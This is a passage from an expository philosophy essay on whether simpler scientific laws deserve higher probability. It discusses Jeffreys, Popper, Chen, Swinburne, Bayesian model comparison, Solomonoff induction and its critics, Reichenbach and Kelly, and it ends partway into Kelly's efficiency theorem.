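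Giving one favoured law a high prior is easy, but scientists choose among infinitely many laws, and the priors of laws that exclude each other cannot add up to more than 1. Jeffreys proposed that "the simpler laws have the greater prior probability", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his rule for calculating it. A law written as a differential equation has the prior 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the sum of its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. Each extra unit of complexity therefore halves the prior. These priors would add up to more than 1 if too many laws had the same k, but one could prevent this by dividing 2⁻ᵏ among all the laws with that k. Ray Solomonoff later based priors on the length of computer programs rather than on Jeffreys's measure of complexity.

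A positive prior achieves more than it may seem to. Suppose that a law L implies a series of predictions E₁, E₂ and so on, and that all of them come true. Bayes' rule gives

p(L | E₁, …, Eₙ) = p(L) / [p(E₁) × p(E₂ | E₁) × … × p(Eₙ | E₁, …, Eₙ₋₁)]

The left side cannot exceed 1, so the product in the brackets can never fall below p(L), however many predictions are added. The later factors must therefore approach 1, so an observer who gives the true law any positive prior will eventually become nearly certain of each new prediction. If the prior is 1/1,000, the observer can give at most nine of the predictions a probability of one half or less, because ten such factors would make the product smaller than 1/1,000.

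This result answers the claim that experience can't support predictions, for anyone who grants the positive prior. However, it does not favour simple laws, because the same guarantee holds for a complicated law that has a positive prior and is true. An observer also can't learn from the result whether she has already reached the stage at which her predictions can be trusted.

### Popper's objection

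Karl Popper objected that Jeffreys's priors contradict the axioms of probability. For example, the equation d²y/dx² = 0, whose solutions are the straight lines, has order 2, degree 1 and a single coefficient of 1, so k = 4 and Jeffreys's rule gives it a prior of 1/16. The equation d³y/dx³ = 0 has k = 5 and a prior of 1/32. But its solutions are the parabolas y = a + bx + cx² and, when c = 0, the straight lines. Any curve that satisfies the first equation therefore also satisfies the second, so the first cannot be more probable. Popper concluded that the straight lines have the lower prior, and he preferred simple hypotheses because they are easier to refute.

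The usual reply is to compare hypotheses that exclude each other. If the second hypothesis covers only the parabolas with nonzero c, no curve satisfies both hypotheses, so it is consistent to give the first a prior of 1/16 and the second 1/32. It is equally consistent to swap the two priors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about entities, noting that no axiom of probability makes "a exists and b does not" more probable than "a and b both exist". The reply shows that favouring simple laws is consistent, but it gives no reason to favour them.

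The restriction is not ad hoc, because scientists do ask whether a further term is needed at all, as well as how large it is. Jeffreys remarked that they would discard on sight a law of gravitation in which the power of the distance differed from 2 only in the eighth decimal place. Someone who spread her prior smoothly over all possible powers could not share this attitude, because she would give the power of exactly 2 a probability of zero. To take that value seriously, she must give it a positive probability. "All cases are favourable" is also a single point, at the end of the range of possible proportions, and so is c = 0. Wrinch and Jeffreys needed a positive prior probability for the special value in each case, and Popper's objection shows only that they have to state the alternative as "some other value".

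The philosopher of physics Eddy Keming Chen answers Popper differently in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2025). He proposes that a simpler proposition is more likely to be a law, but does not claim that it is more likely to be true. He compares Einstein's equation in general relativity with a complicated rival that allows every spacetime Einstein's equation allows and some others. The rival is at least as likely to be true because it rules out less. But a truth need not be a law, so Einstein's equation can still be more likely to be the fundamental law. For instance, one could consistently give Einstein's equation a probability of 0.5 of being true and 0.4 of being the law, and give its rival 0.6 and 0.1.

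Chen's version also covers cases in which neither theory contains the other. Suppose someone thinks a simple theory A is more probable than a worse theory B, and B is more probable than the ugly combination "A or C", where C is worse still. She has contradicted herself, since "A or C" must be at least as probable as A. Whatever a theory entails is at least as probable as the theory itself, but it may be less simple. Restricting the comparison to complete, mutually exclusive theories avoids this problem too, because "A or C" is then not one of the competitors.

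### The counting argument

Consistency alone doesn't determine whether simpler hypotheses have higher priors, but a short arithmetical argument seems to settle the question. Suppose there are infinitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses, with only finitely many at each degree of complexity (as only finitely many sentences have a given length). Their priors add up to at most 1, so at most ten of them can have a prior of 1/10 or above, and at most 1,000 can have a prior of 1/1,000 or above. For any threshold above zero, only finitely many hypotheses can reach it, so all hypotheses beyond some degree of complexity fall below it. Priors must therefore tend to zero as complexity increases.

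The argument assumes nothing about nature, and it establishes only a weak preference for simplicity. Any hypothesis with a positive prior is more probable than all but finitely many of the more complex ones, but there can be any finite number of exceptions. Suppose there is one hypothesis at each level of complexity, and the simplest has a prior of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Now reverse the priors of the first thousand, so that the simplest gets 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the thousandth gets 1/2. The priors still add up to 1 and still tend to zero, but among the first thousand hypotheses, the more complex of any two is always more probable.

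The thousand could instead be a million, or every hypothesis anyone will ever write down. Both curves in the three-point case have short equations, so they fall within such a range, and the counting argument doesn't determine which should have the higher prior.

The priors must also tend to zero along a list of the same hypotheses in random order, so the result is not specific to complexity. The argument does not apply at all when simplicity means having few adjustable parameters, because infinitely many straight lines have the same number of parameters. Chen does not rely on the argument. He suggests that requiring the priors over all possible laws to add up to 1 may be too demanding, and he states his own principle as a comparison between pairs of laws.

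### Simplicity as a basic principle

If neither the axioms of probability nor the number of hypotheses determines how to rank the hypotheses that people actually consider, a defender can claim that ranking simpler ones higher is itself a basic principle of reasoning. Jeffreys (1931) held that scientists work with two kinds of data, sensations and general principles for treating the information the senses provide. On this view, it's a mistake to look to observations for a justification for favoring simple laws.

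Richard Swinburne defends the boldest version of this view in *Simplitatea ca dovada a adevarului* (Romanian for "simplicity as evidence of truth"). He holds that the simplest available explanation is more likely to be true than any of its rivals, and that its predictions are more likely to be true as well. *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007) quotes the conditions on this thesis, which are that the theories have equal scope, make the observed data equally probable, and fit equally well with background knowledge. The line and the cubic through three points meet the first two conditions, and they meet the third if nobody knows anything about where the points came from.

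Swinburne argues from judgements about particular cases. Scientists regard the predictions of nearly all the theories that fit their data as absurd. If the theories are otherwise equal, only simplicity can explain why the scientists are right to do so. Justifying this preference by the past success of simple theories would be circular. Swinburne therefore concludes that either these judgements are irrational or the principle of simplicity is a synthetic a priori truth, meaning one that people can know without experience but could deny without contradiction.

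Wittgenstein would accept the first alternative, or at any rate would deny that the judgements have any grounds, so the argument can't persuade him. The *Tractatus* also leaves no room for truths of the kind Swinburne describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it can be hard to tell an a priori defence of simplicity from no defence at all. That is a little unfair to Swinburne. He does show that anyone who rejects the principle without replacing it must give up the belief that the line's predictions are more credible than the cubic's, although having to give up that belief is not evidence that the principle is true.

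Chen defends a similar principle for physical laws in more detail. He grants that there is no a priori reason for the laws to be simple, and he addresses people who believe both that there are objective laws and that scientists can know them. These people face rival theories that no observation can rule out. For example, the standard theory of electromagnetism posits charged particles and a field, which obey a few short equations. A rival theory has no field, and instead includes the values the field would have had, at every place and moment, in an enormously complicated law about how particles move. The particles move exactly as they do in the standard theory, so every instrument gives the same reading. Chen thinks physicists are justified in believing the standard theory, and the relevant difference is that the rival needs a far more complex law.

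He argues that the same principle is a better basis for induction than Hume's uniformity of nature. Under one possible law, force equals mass times acceleration until some moment in the far future, and one-seventh of the fifth power of mass times acceleration from then on. This law fits all the evidence so far, and it is uniform in the sense that the same law, including its change of formula, applies at all times and places. A physicist can reject it for its complexity without rejecting every law that changes with time. For example, a law under which force equals mass times acceleration divided by the time would change steadily and still be simple.

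Chen says the principle needs no justification, and he compares it to the assumption that perception is reliable. He argues that justification has to stop somewhere, and that a principle that makes sense of induction, and of how physicists choose among rival theories, is a good place to stop. He accepts that if the true laws are complicated, the principle will lead scientists away from them and they may never find out. Many people will find this reasonable, but his argument assumes that scientists can know the laws, so at most it shows what anyone who shares that assumption is committed to.

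In *Chen on our access to the physical laws*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that Chen's principle achieves even that much. He objects to the step from laws back to events. After several samples of gold have melted at about 1,064°C, people expect the next one to do the same. But even if the fundamental laws are simple, informative and true, they might not cover the properties that fix melting points, and those properties might vary wildly from planet to planet or from century to century. To rule this out, one has to assume that the events themselves follow a simple pattern. For philosophers who take laws to be just the best summary of all events, this is the same as assuming that the laws are simple. Schwarz argues that those who take laws to be something more than events need both assumptions.

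His objection seems right about induction in Hume's sense, which draws conclusions about the next loaf or the next sunrise. An assumption about which propositions are laws does not yield such a conclusion unless the laws also govern the relevant events. Predicting the fourth point requires a prior that favours simple patterns among the points.

### The Bayesian penalty for flexibility

Some Bayesians hope to avoid assuming that simple laws are more probable before any evidence. Chen discusses Leah Henderson's suggestion that simpler theories may not need higher priors, because the evidence often raises their probability more. Piasini and colleagues relied on this kind of effect to calculate how strongly an ideal reasoner would penalise the more flexible of two shapes.

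In the simplest case, one hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the other is that it has some unknown chance of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable. In ten tosses, a fair coin gives exactly five heads with a probability of 252/1,024, or about 0.246. The second hypothesis makes each of the eleven possible totals equally probable, so five heads has a probability of 1/11, or about 0.091. Five heads favours the fair coin by about 2.7 to 1. Nine heads has a probability of only 10/1,024 if the coin is fair, but still 1/11 under the second hypothesis, so it favours the second hypothesis by about 9.3 to 1.

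The first result doesn't depend on giving the fair coin a higher prior. The flexible hypothesis allows a chance of one half, so at its best it fits five heads as well as the fair-coin hypothesis does. But the probability it gives the evidence is an average over all the values it allows, and most of them fit five heads badly. A hypothesis that could have fitted almost any result therefore gains little when one particular result occurs. Someone can accept this penalty without accepting the prior that Wrinch and Jeffreys gave to simple laws, or the reverse.

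The size of the penalty depends on a different prior, which spreads probability over the values of the adjustable parameter. For example, someone might expect an unfair coin to be only slightly biased, or to be strongly biased toward either heads or tails.

| Prior over the chance of heads if the coin need not be fair | Five heads in ten tosses | Nine heads in ten tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin | 9.3 to 1 against it |
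| Even from 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.07 to 1 for the fair coin | 1.4 to 1 against it |
| Either 0.1 or 0.9, equally probable | 165 to 1 for the fair coin | 20 to 1 against it |

With the same five heads, the penalty ranges from almost nothing to a factor of 165, depending on the prior. Calling the even spread from 0 to 1 neutral does not remove this dependence, because the chance of heads is not the only number that can describe a bias. If we write that chance as the square of the sine of an angle and spread the prior evenly over angles from 0 to 90 degrees, five heads favour the fair coin by about 4.1 to 1.

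The choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. If a coin lands heads exactly 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses, the result favours the fair coin by about 80 to 1 under the even prior from 0 to 1, and by about 16 to 1 under the even prior from 0.4 to 0.6. Both figures grow with the square root of the number of tosses, while the ratio between them stays at about five. If the coin is fair, people with different smooth priors will therefore eventually agree that it is, though one of them may need twenty-five times as many tosses to reach the same odds.

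The penalty applies to hypotheses that spread their probability widely, and a complicated hypothesis need not do so. The cubic rival to y = x, for example, is not penalised. Chen makes the same point about his physical examples. In them, the more complex theory gives the actual evidence at least as high a probability as the simpler one does, so only a higher prior can favour the simpler theory.

The setup of the coin problem also contains a hidden prior. If the two hypotheses begin with equal probabilities, five heads raise the probability that the coin is fair from 50% to about 73%. Suppose instead that someone gives the same prior to each of 101 possible chances of heads, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A chance of exactly 0.5 then starts at about 1%, and the same five heads raise it to only about 2.7%, barely above the probability of its neighbour, 0.51. The evidence is equally strong in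 both cases. Someone who starts with equal probabilities for the two hypotheses reaches a high probability for the fair coin because she puts half of her prior on a single value and divides the other half among all the rest. Wrinch and Jeffreys concentrate prior probability on their laws in the same way. She can defend her prior by pointing out that mints make coins roughly symmetrical and that symmetrical coins land heads about half the time. A physicist who concentrates prior probability on a power of exactly 2 in the law of gravitation knows of no comparable process that produces laws.

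## Solomonoff's theory: simplicity as the length of a computer program

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers far more hypotheses than Jeffreys's rule for differential equations. His prior applies to every hypothesis whose predictions a computer could calculate, and it measures simplicity by the length of computer programs. Some of his followers claim that it solves the problem of induction.

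### Predicting with random programs

Solomonoff treated induction as the task of continuing a sequence of 0s and 1s. For example, we can write 1 for each day the sun rises and 0 for each day it doesn't, then ask how probable it is that the next digit is 1. Measurements fit this format too, because a computer can store any measurement as a string of binary digits, or bits.

The theory also needs a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run. An ordinary laptop would be universal if it had unlimited memory. Solomonoff's computer reads a string of bits as its program and prints bits one at a time, without erasing any.

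Now suppose that someone chooses the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance that the first 12 tosses spell out a particular 12-bit program is 1/2¹², or 1/4,096. For a program of length ℓ, the chance is 2⁻ˡ. To find the probability that the output begins with some string x, add up these chances:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

To avoid counting anything twice, the sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to the end of one already included. To predict the next bit, compare the two ways in which x could continue:

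probability that the next bit is 1 = M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

We divide by M(x0) + M(x1) rather than by M(x) because some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else.

Solomonoff starts from equal probabilities, as the *Tractatus* does, but he assigns them to the strings of coin tosses that serve as programs rather than to the observations. One in 4,096 long input strings begins with a given 12-bit program, while only about one in a billion begins with a given 30-bit program. The output of short programs is therefore much more probable.

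### A regular string and an irregular one

Suppose the observed data are the 20 bits 01010101010101010101. To keep the arithmetic short, consider only three programs, with invented lengths. A 12-bit program prints 01 over and over. A 20-bit program prints 01 ten times and then 1s forever; it is longer because it has to specify when to change. The third starts with a 10-bit instruction to copy all later input to the output, so it needs 10 + 20 = 30 bits to produce these data, and one more for each further bit.

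The 12-bit program predicts 0 next, with a weight of 2⁻¹², and the 20-bit program predicts 1, with a weight of 2⁻²⁰. Copying adds 2⁻³¹ to each side, which is too little to matter. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore about 256/257, or 0.996.

Now suppose the data are 01101000110111100010, and that no short program prints them, so a program has to contain the digits and copy them out. Producing the data followed by 0 takes 31 bits, as does producing the data followed by 1, so each continuation has a probability of one half. The predictor therefore makes no guess about how this string continues, although it extends the pattern in the first string.

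The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K and named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s with a thousand random digits. A short program prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits must contain more or less the whole list. Most strings, like the random digits, have no program much shorter than themselves. Whichever computer one uses, fewer than one string in 500 of a given length has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself, because there are not enough short programs for the rest.

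Solomonoff's predictor keeps the weight of every program that fits the data. It therefore departs slightly from Occam's razor as Wittgenstein described it, on which we adopt the simplest law and discard the others. Rathmanner and Hutter present this approach as a compromise between Occam and the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised people to keep every theory consistent with their observations.

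### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor's errors have a finite total. Suppose that some process generates the data, and that a computer could calculate the probability μ with which it produces each bit. The process may be random, like tosses of a coin with a bias of 2/3, or it may follow a fixed rule, like one that prints π in binary. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for a 1 and the true probability, and square it. The theorem limits the expected total of these squares, however long the sequence:

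total expected squared error ≤ −½ ln w

Here w is the weight the predictor gives to μ, roughly 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The limit is therefore about ½ ln 2 × K(μ), or 0.35 times the complexity of the process in bits. Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* gives this figure, and Hutter's *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (2000) gives the same one, up to an added constant. Adding up the squared errors for both symbols, 0 and 1, doubles the limit.

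If the shortest program for the process has 100 bits, the limit is about 35. An error of 0.5 in a probability adds 0.25 to the total, so on average the predictor can make at most about 139 errors of that size, even in an infinite sequence.

The proof extends the argument that any positive prior eventually leads to good predictions. Some program turns random input into data with exactly the probabilities μ, so M(x) is at least w × μ(x) for every string x. The ratio μ(x)/M(x) therefore never exceeds 1/w, and its logarithm never exceeds −ln w. Whenever the predictor's probability differs from the true one, the expected logarithm grows by at least twice the squared difference, so the expected sum of the squared differences is at most −½ ln w.

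### The claim to have answered Hume

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. They accept that no number of instances can prove a generalisation, a point the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus made long before Hume. But they reply that this shows only that nobody should give a generalisation a probability of 1.

The theorem bears on Hume's dilemma more directly than this reply does. Hume argued that no demonstration can establish that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The theorem demonstrates that if any computable rule governs the data, however complicated, the predictor's probabilities will come to match it. It doesn't show that nature is uniform or that its laws are simple. Someone using the predictor doesn't have to choose between a line and a cubic in advance, because there are programs for both. If the true law is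 complicated, she needs more data. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that has learned to answer algebra questions and is suddenly given linguistics questions. It will make new errors, and the theorem allows for them, because a process that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description.

Rathmanner and Hutter also argue that assuming a computable rule excludes very little. Scientists state their models as precise rules, and a programmer can write any of them as a program. Quantum mechanics involves random events, but a program can calculate their probabilities.

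This is a much weaker assumption than the Uniformity Principle, but it is still an assumption about the world. We can imagine without contradiction data that follow no computable rule, so Hume could ask what reason we have to think our data follow one. Experience can't settle this, because every finite string is the beginning of some computable sequence.

Hutter defends Occam's razor in another way in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009). He assumes that all computable universes exist and that we are in one chosen at random, with equal probability for all programs up to some length that fit our observations. Many more long programs begin with a given short program than with a given longer one, so we are probably in a universe with a short program. This would make simple laws more likely to predict correctly, not just easier to learn. But someone who doubts that the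 sun will rise tomorrow is unlikely to grant that all computable universes exist, or that we are in a randomly chosen one.

### How much the choice of computer matters

Hutter calls Kolmogorov complexity a universal and objective measure in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011). But different universal computers use different instructions, so the shortest program for a string may be short on one and long on another. Whether every measure of simplicity depends on a choice of language in this way is a wider question. For Kolmogorov complexity, the invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal computers A and B, there is a constant c such that for every string x

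K on A ≤ K on B + c

This is because A can run a program that imitates B. If a program makes B print x, A can print x by running the imitation program followed by that same program. The constant c is the length of the imitation program, which doesn't depend on x, so c matters less by comparison as strings get longer.

But on finite data, even a constant of 100 bits can matter a great deal. Suppose we have observed a thousand 0s. On computer A, a program that prints 0s forever takes 10 bits, and a program that prints a thousand 0s and then 1s forever takes 30. If we consider only these two programs, A's predictor favours another 0 by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. With a constant of 100, the theorem allows the first program to take as many as 110 bits on computer B. If the second still takes 30, B's predictor, given the same data, favours a 1 by 2⁸⁰ to 1, or more than a trillion trillion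 to one.

If the next bit is 0, B's program for a change at that point is ruled out, but B may have another short program for a change later on. The number of these mistakes is limited, and the limit depends, as with any positive prior, on the weight of the true hypothesis. On A, the program for endless 0s has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, so A's predictor can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 10 times. On B, the limit is 110. The constant therefore allows up to 100 extra mistakes, and the theorem doesn't require them to come early. Someone who uses B may observe a million 0s and still make most of her mistakes after that.

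A constant of 100 bits is also small, since a program that imitates one everyday programming language in another is usually far longer. Across all pairs of computers, the constant has no upper limit. For any string, however irregular, there is a universal computer on which its complexity is 1 bit.

Rathmanner and Hutter regard such computers as a philosophical nuisance. A computer on which a long irregular string has a one-bit program must have that string built into it, and nobody would build it in without already knowing the string. They suggest using only "natural" computers, which have no such biases, and propose that a computer is natural if a short program can imitate it on a reference computer that everyone accepts. But they admit that there is no agreed reference computer, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. In practice, their proposal rules out the extreme cases,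 but it doesn't help people choose between two computers that each seem natural to their users. People who disagree about which hypothesis is simpler face that choice.

Solomonoff at first looked for an objective computer, but later accepted that the choice of computer expresses what a person already believes. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, he recommends putting this knowledge into the computer by giving short names to concepts that are likely to be useful. This is sensible, but it makes the length of a program depend partly on someone's expectations, so those expectations can't be justified by pointing out that the programs are short.

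### Whether simplicity does any work in the theorem

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, objects that the convergence theorem would not justify a preference for simplicity even if everyone agreed on which computer to use. The argument he criticises is that Solomonoff's predictors favour strings that a short program can print and are reliable in essentially every case, so favouring simplicity makes a predictor reliable.

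Sterkenburg relies on a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2013. It concerns "effective" hypotheses, those whose probabilities a computer can approximate ever more closely from below, but with no known bound on the error. One can make a Bayesian predictor by giving every effective hypothesis a positive prior and averaging their predictions, provided that the priors are also effective. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that these predictors are exactly Solomonoff's. Each choice of computer corresponds to a choice of priors, and vice versa.

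We can therefore restate the argument without mentioning simplicity. In using the predictors, we assume that an effective process generates the data, and they are reliable if one does. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument yields only what we assumed. Bayesian predictors are reliable in the same way for any countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one, whether or not the list has anything to do with computers. If the true hypothesis has prior w, the same limit of −½ ln w applies to the squared errors.

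That limit therefore also applies to a predictor with the counting argument's reversed priors, which favour complexity among the first thousand hypotheses. The true hypothesis needs a positive prior, but not a higher prior than its more complex rivals.

A defender of simplicity could point out that the size of the limit also matters. If the true process has a short program, a predictor that gives short programs higher priors will make fewer errors than the one with reversed priors. But if the true process is the thousandth on the list, the predictor with reversed priors will do much better. Preferring the first predictor therefore requires expecting simple processes more often than complex ones, which is the assumption that needed defending.

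A later review, *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026), adds that the connection with short programs is optional. Solomonoff chose his programs with a fair coin, which makes a program's probability depend on its length. With a biased coin, the probability would also depend on which bits the program contains. The same predictors would still result, but they would be matched to different computers.

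This objection seems to me decisive against the claim that the theorem justifies Occam's razor, but it does not make the theorem worthless.

 It still shows how to build a predictor that learns any computable pattern, and Sterkenburg suggests a more promising use for that result.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Computability is a limit on what people can calculate, and we have little reason to think it also limits nature. It is more plausible as a limit on methods of prediction, since a method has to be something people could carry out. Sterkenburg therefore considers dropping the assumption that nature is computable and asking instead whether one predictor could do about as well as every computable predictor.

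Simplicity could justify induction in one sense. The surprise of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a probability of one half gives a surprise of 1 bit, and one quarter gives 2. A list of predictors can be combined by taking a weighted average of their predictions, giving each predictor an initial weight and raising the weights of those that predict well. Whatever the world is like, and so on every possible sequence, the combination's total surprise exceeds that of any predictor on the list by at most −log₂ of that predictor's initial weight. For a predictor with an initial weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, the difference is at most 50 bits, however long the sequence. If the list contained every computable predictor, the combination would succeed whenever any computable method did, and that would be a serious answer to Hume.

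However, no computer could carry out this combined method. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the reason in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to found a logic of induction. Given any computable predictor, we can calculate its probability that the first bit is 1, then choose a bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. We can then give the predictor that bit as input and choose the next one in the same way. Repeating this produces an infinite sequence that a computer can print, because it can calculate each prediction. But the predictor never assigns the correct bit a probability above one half. So every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence.

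For example, after n bits, s of them 1s, Laplace's rule gives the next bit a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Suppose we build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the rule gives the lower probability, and choosing 0 when there is a tie. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1. It returns to 1/2, so the third is 0, and then falls to 2/5, so the fourth is 1. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is therefore 0101 repeated forever, which is an obvious pattern. A more sophisticated predictor would learn this sequence, but would fail on a more complicated one built in the same way from its own predictions.

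Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and no general method can identify the programs that will run forever without printing it. A computer can still approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The mathematician Leonid Levin made this weaker kind of computability precise.

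That does not fully escape Putnam's argument, because a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities. As the computer finds more programs, M(x1) and M(x0) both rise, so the predicted probability may go up and then down again. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that nobody can approximate the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that uses a version of Putnam's construction. Someone predicting tomorrow's weather must also stop calculating today. If she stops by a computable rule, her method is computable, so there is a computable sequence it will never learn. Without such a rule, she has no method that a computer could follow.

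### The dilemma over approximations

Solomonoff's theory has two main difficulties. Its predictions depend on the choice of computer, and no algorithm can compute them exactly. Supporters reply to the first that predictors based on different computers almost surely agree in the long run, and to the second that there are computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that supporters cannot use both replies.

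Solomonoff's predictors come to agree because each gives some weight to every possibility that the others give weight to. Computable approximations need not do this. By Putnam's argument, each approximation gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, and a different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Neth illustrates this with a prior that treats all strings of the same length as equally probable, so the next bit always has a probability of 1/2, whatever the data so far. Another prior gives probability 1 to the data being all 0s. If the data are all 0s, the predictions of the two priors will never converge. Neither prior is a serious candidate for scientific use, but they show that computable priors need not converge.

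If we accepted only approximations that rule out the same sequences, they would converge. But they would all rule out some computable sequence before any data came in, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

Neth also considers a defender who says that her real probabilities are Solomonoff's and that she uses approximations only to calculate them, as an engineer uses a rounded value of π. He doubts that a person or a machine could have incomputable probabilities, because anything physical seems able to represent and act on only computable ones. The comparison with π also supports his view, because π is computable and the engineer can find out how large her rounding error is, while someone who approximates Solomonoff's predictions has no general way to find out how far off she is.

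Solomonoff thought his theory could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods, and papers such as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) compare neural networks with it. But Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, given a suitable choice of universal computer and limit on running time. This includes a method that expects every run of 0s to end. Anyone who prefers the method that expects more 0s needs a reason to favour some computers or approximations over others, but the convergence theorem applies equally to predictors based on any universal computer.

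## The view that preferring simplicity is the best route to the truth, even a complex truth

Since a guarantee of eventual success doesn't favour simplicity, its defenders need to find some other advantage that a preference for simplicity has over rival preferences. It could have such an advantage without making the next prediction likely to be correct. For example, someone who has lost her keys may do well to search the small rooms first, even if the keys are no more likely to be there, because she can rule those rooms out sooner. Several philosophers have defended rules of inquiry in this way.

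### Reichenbach's wager

Reichenbach, in *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, accepted Hume's arguments but thought Hume asked for too much in assuming that to justify an induction, one must show that its conclusion is true. He gave the example of a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could, which is reason enough to operate. Reichenbach admitted that the doctor learned this by induction, so a defence of induction itself would have to reach the same kind of conclusion without using induction.

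Reichenbach thought that induction aims to find the limit of a frequency, the value around which a proportion settles as cases accumulate. A law without exceptions is the special case in which the limit is 1. His rule is to estimate the limit as the proportion observed so far, and to revise the estimate as new cases come in. If there is a limit, the rule must find it, because the observed proportion by definition eventually approaches the limit and stays close to it. If there is no limit, no method can find one. People therefore lose nothing by using the rule, even though they don't know whether the world is orderly enough for it to work.

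But other rules have the same guarantee. Suppose that 60 of the first 100 tosses of a coin land heads. Reichenbach's rule gives an estimate of 0.6. Another rule adds c/n to the observed proportion, where n is the number of tosses and c is a constant. With c = 30 it gives 0.9, and with c = −50 it gives 0.1. After a million tosses these corrections shrink to 0.00003 and −0.00005, so all three rules approach the same limit. But for any finite number of tosses, we can get any estimate by choosing a suitable c.

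Reichenbach knew about such corrections. He preferred the rule without one because it carried "the smallest risk", and he thought the choice mattered little because all the rules reach the same value in the end. Elsewhere he appealed to what he called descriptive simplicity, which is a convenience and not a sign of truth. The uncorrected rule is easier to handle, and ease may decide between methods that reach the same goal. But someone who has to bet on the 101st toss can't choose between 0.6 and 0.1 for convenience. She also can't show that 0.6 is the less risky estimate unless she knows how far observed proportions usually lie from their limits, which she could learn only by induction.

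The rule also doesn't choose between curves. In the three-point case, the proportion of observed points on the curve is 1 for both the line and its cubic rival, so the rule supports both.

### Popper on laws that are easy to refute

Karl Popper thought simple laws less probable than complex ones, but valued them because they rule out more observations. Any two points lie on some straight line, but a third may not, so three measurements can refute the claim that a relation is a straight line. Refuting the claim that it is either a line or a parabola takes at least four. Popper identified a law's simplicity with how easily observations could refute it. He recommended trying simple laws first because scientists will find out soonest if those laws are wrong. He called a law that survives severe tests "corroborated", a description of its past record that does not predict its future success.

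This measure doesn't always match what people mean by simplicity. "Planets move in ellipses and all swans are white" rules out more than "planets move in ellipses", but nobody would call it simpler. The measure also doesn't rank the line and the cubic through three points, because a single measurement at x = 4 could refute either.

In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), the American philosopher Kevin Kelly calls it wishful thinking to infer that a law is true because it is testable. If the truth is complex, it lacks the attractive properties of simple laws. Popper made no such inference, so the criticism applies to people who borrow his account to support belief. But Popper still needs to explain how starting with simple laws helps scientists find a complex truth.

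Waiting for a refutation can also fail completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* gives the example of an ornithologist who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. If she has seen 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group could be the exceptions. No number of observations can refute either hypothesis, so if she starts with the false one and waits for a refutation, she will keep it forever. She does better to switch whenever more than 70% of the swans she has seen are of the other colour. The exceptions eventually run out, so this method converges to the truth, meaning that it settles on the true hypothesis and stays there, though she can never be certain that it has done so.

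### Kelly's efficiency theorem

Convergence alone is a weak requirement because, as the philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out, a method can converge while giving absurd answers for the first thousand observations. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, compares convergent methods by how many false answers they give, how often they change their answer, and how late those changes come. The idea comes from computer science, where programmers compare programs for the same problem by how much time or memory they use.

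In one of Kelly's examples, a physicist knows that y is a polynomial in x and wants to know which terms it contains. Her instruments give a range for each value of y, and the ranges narrow as the instruments improve. Suppose she measures y at several points between x = 0 and x = 1 and always finds it within 0.01 of 2. The constant law y = 2 fits these data, but so does y = 2 + 0.005x. If the second law is true, better instruments will eventually show that y is larger at x = 1 than at x = 0, and then no constant law will fit. Kelly calls such a discovery an empirical effect. An effect appears only if the term is present, and there is no limit on how long it may take to appear, because the coefficient may be extremely small. Once the slope has appeared, an even smaller x² term may still be hidden.

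At each stage, a method either names a set of terms or gives no answer. It converges if, whatever the polynomial is, it eventually names the right terms and never changes its answer after that. A retraction occurs when the method withdraws an answer.

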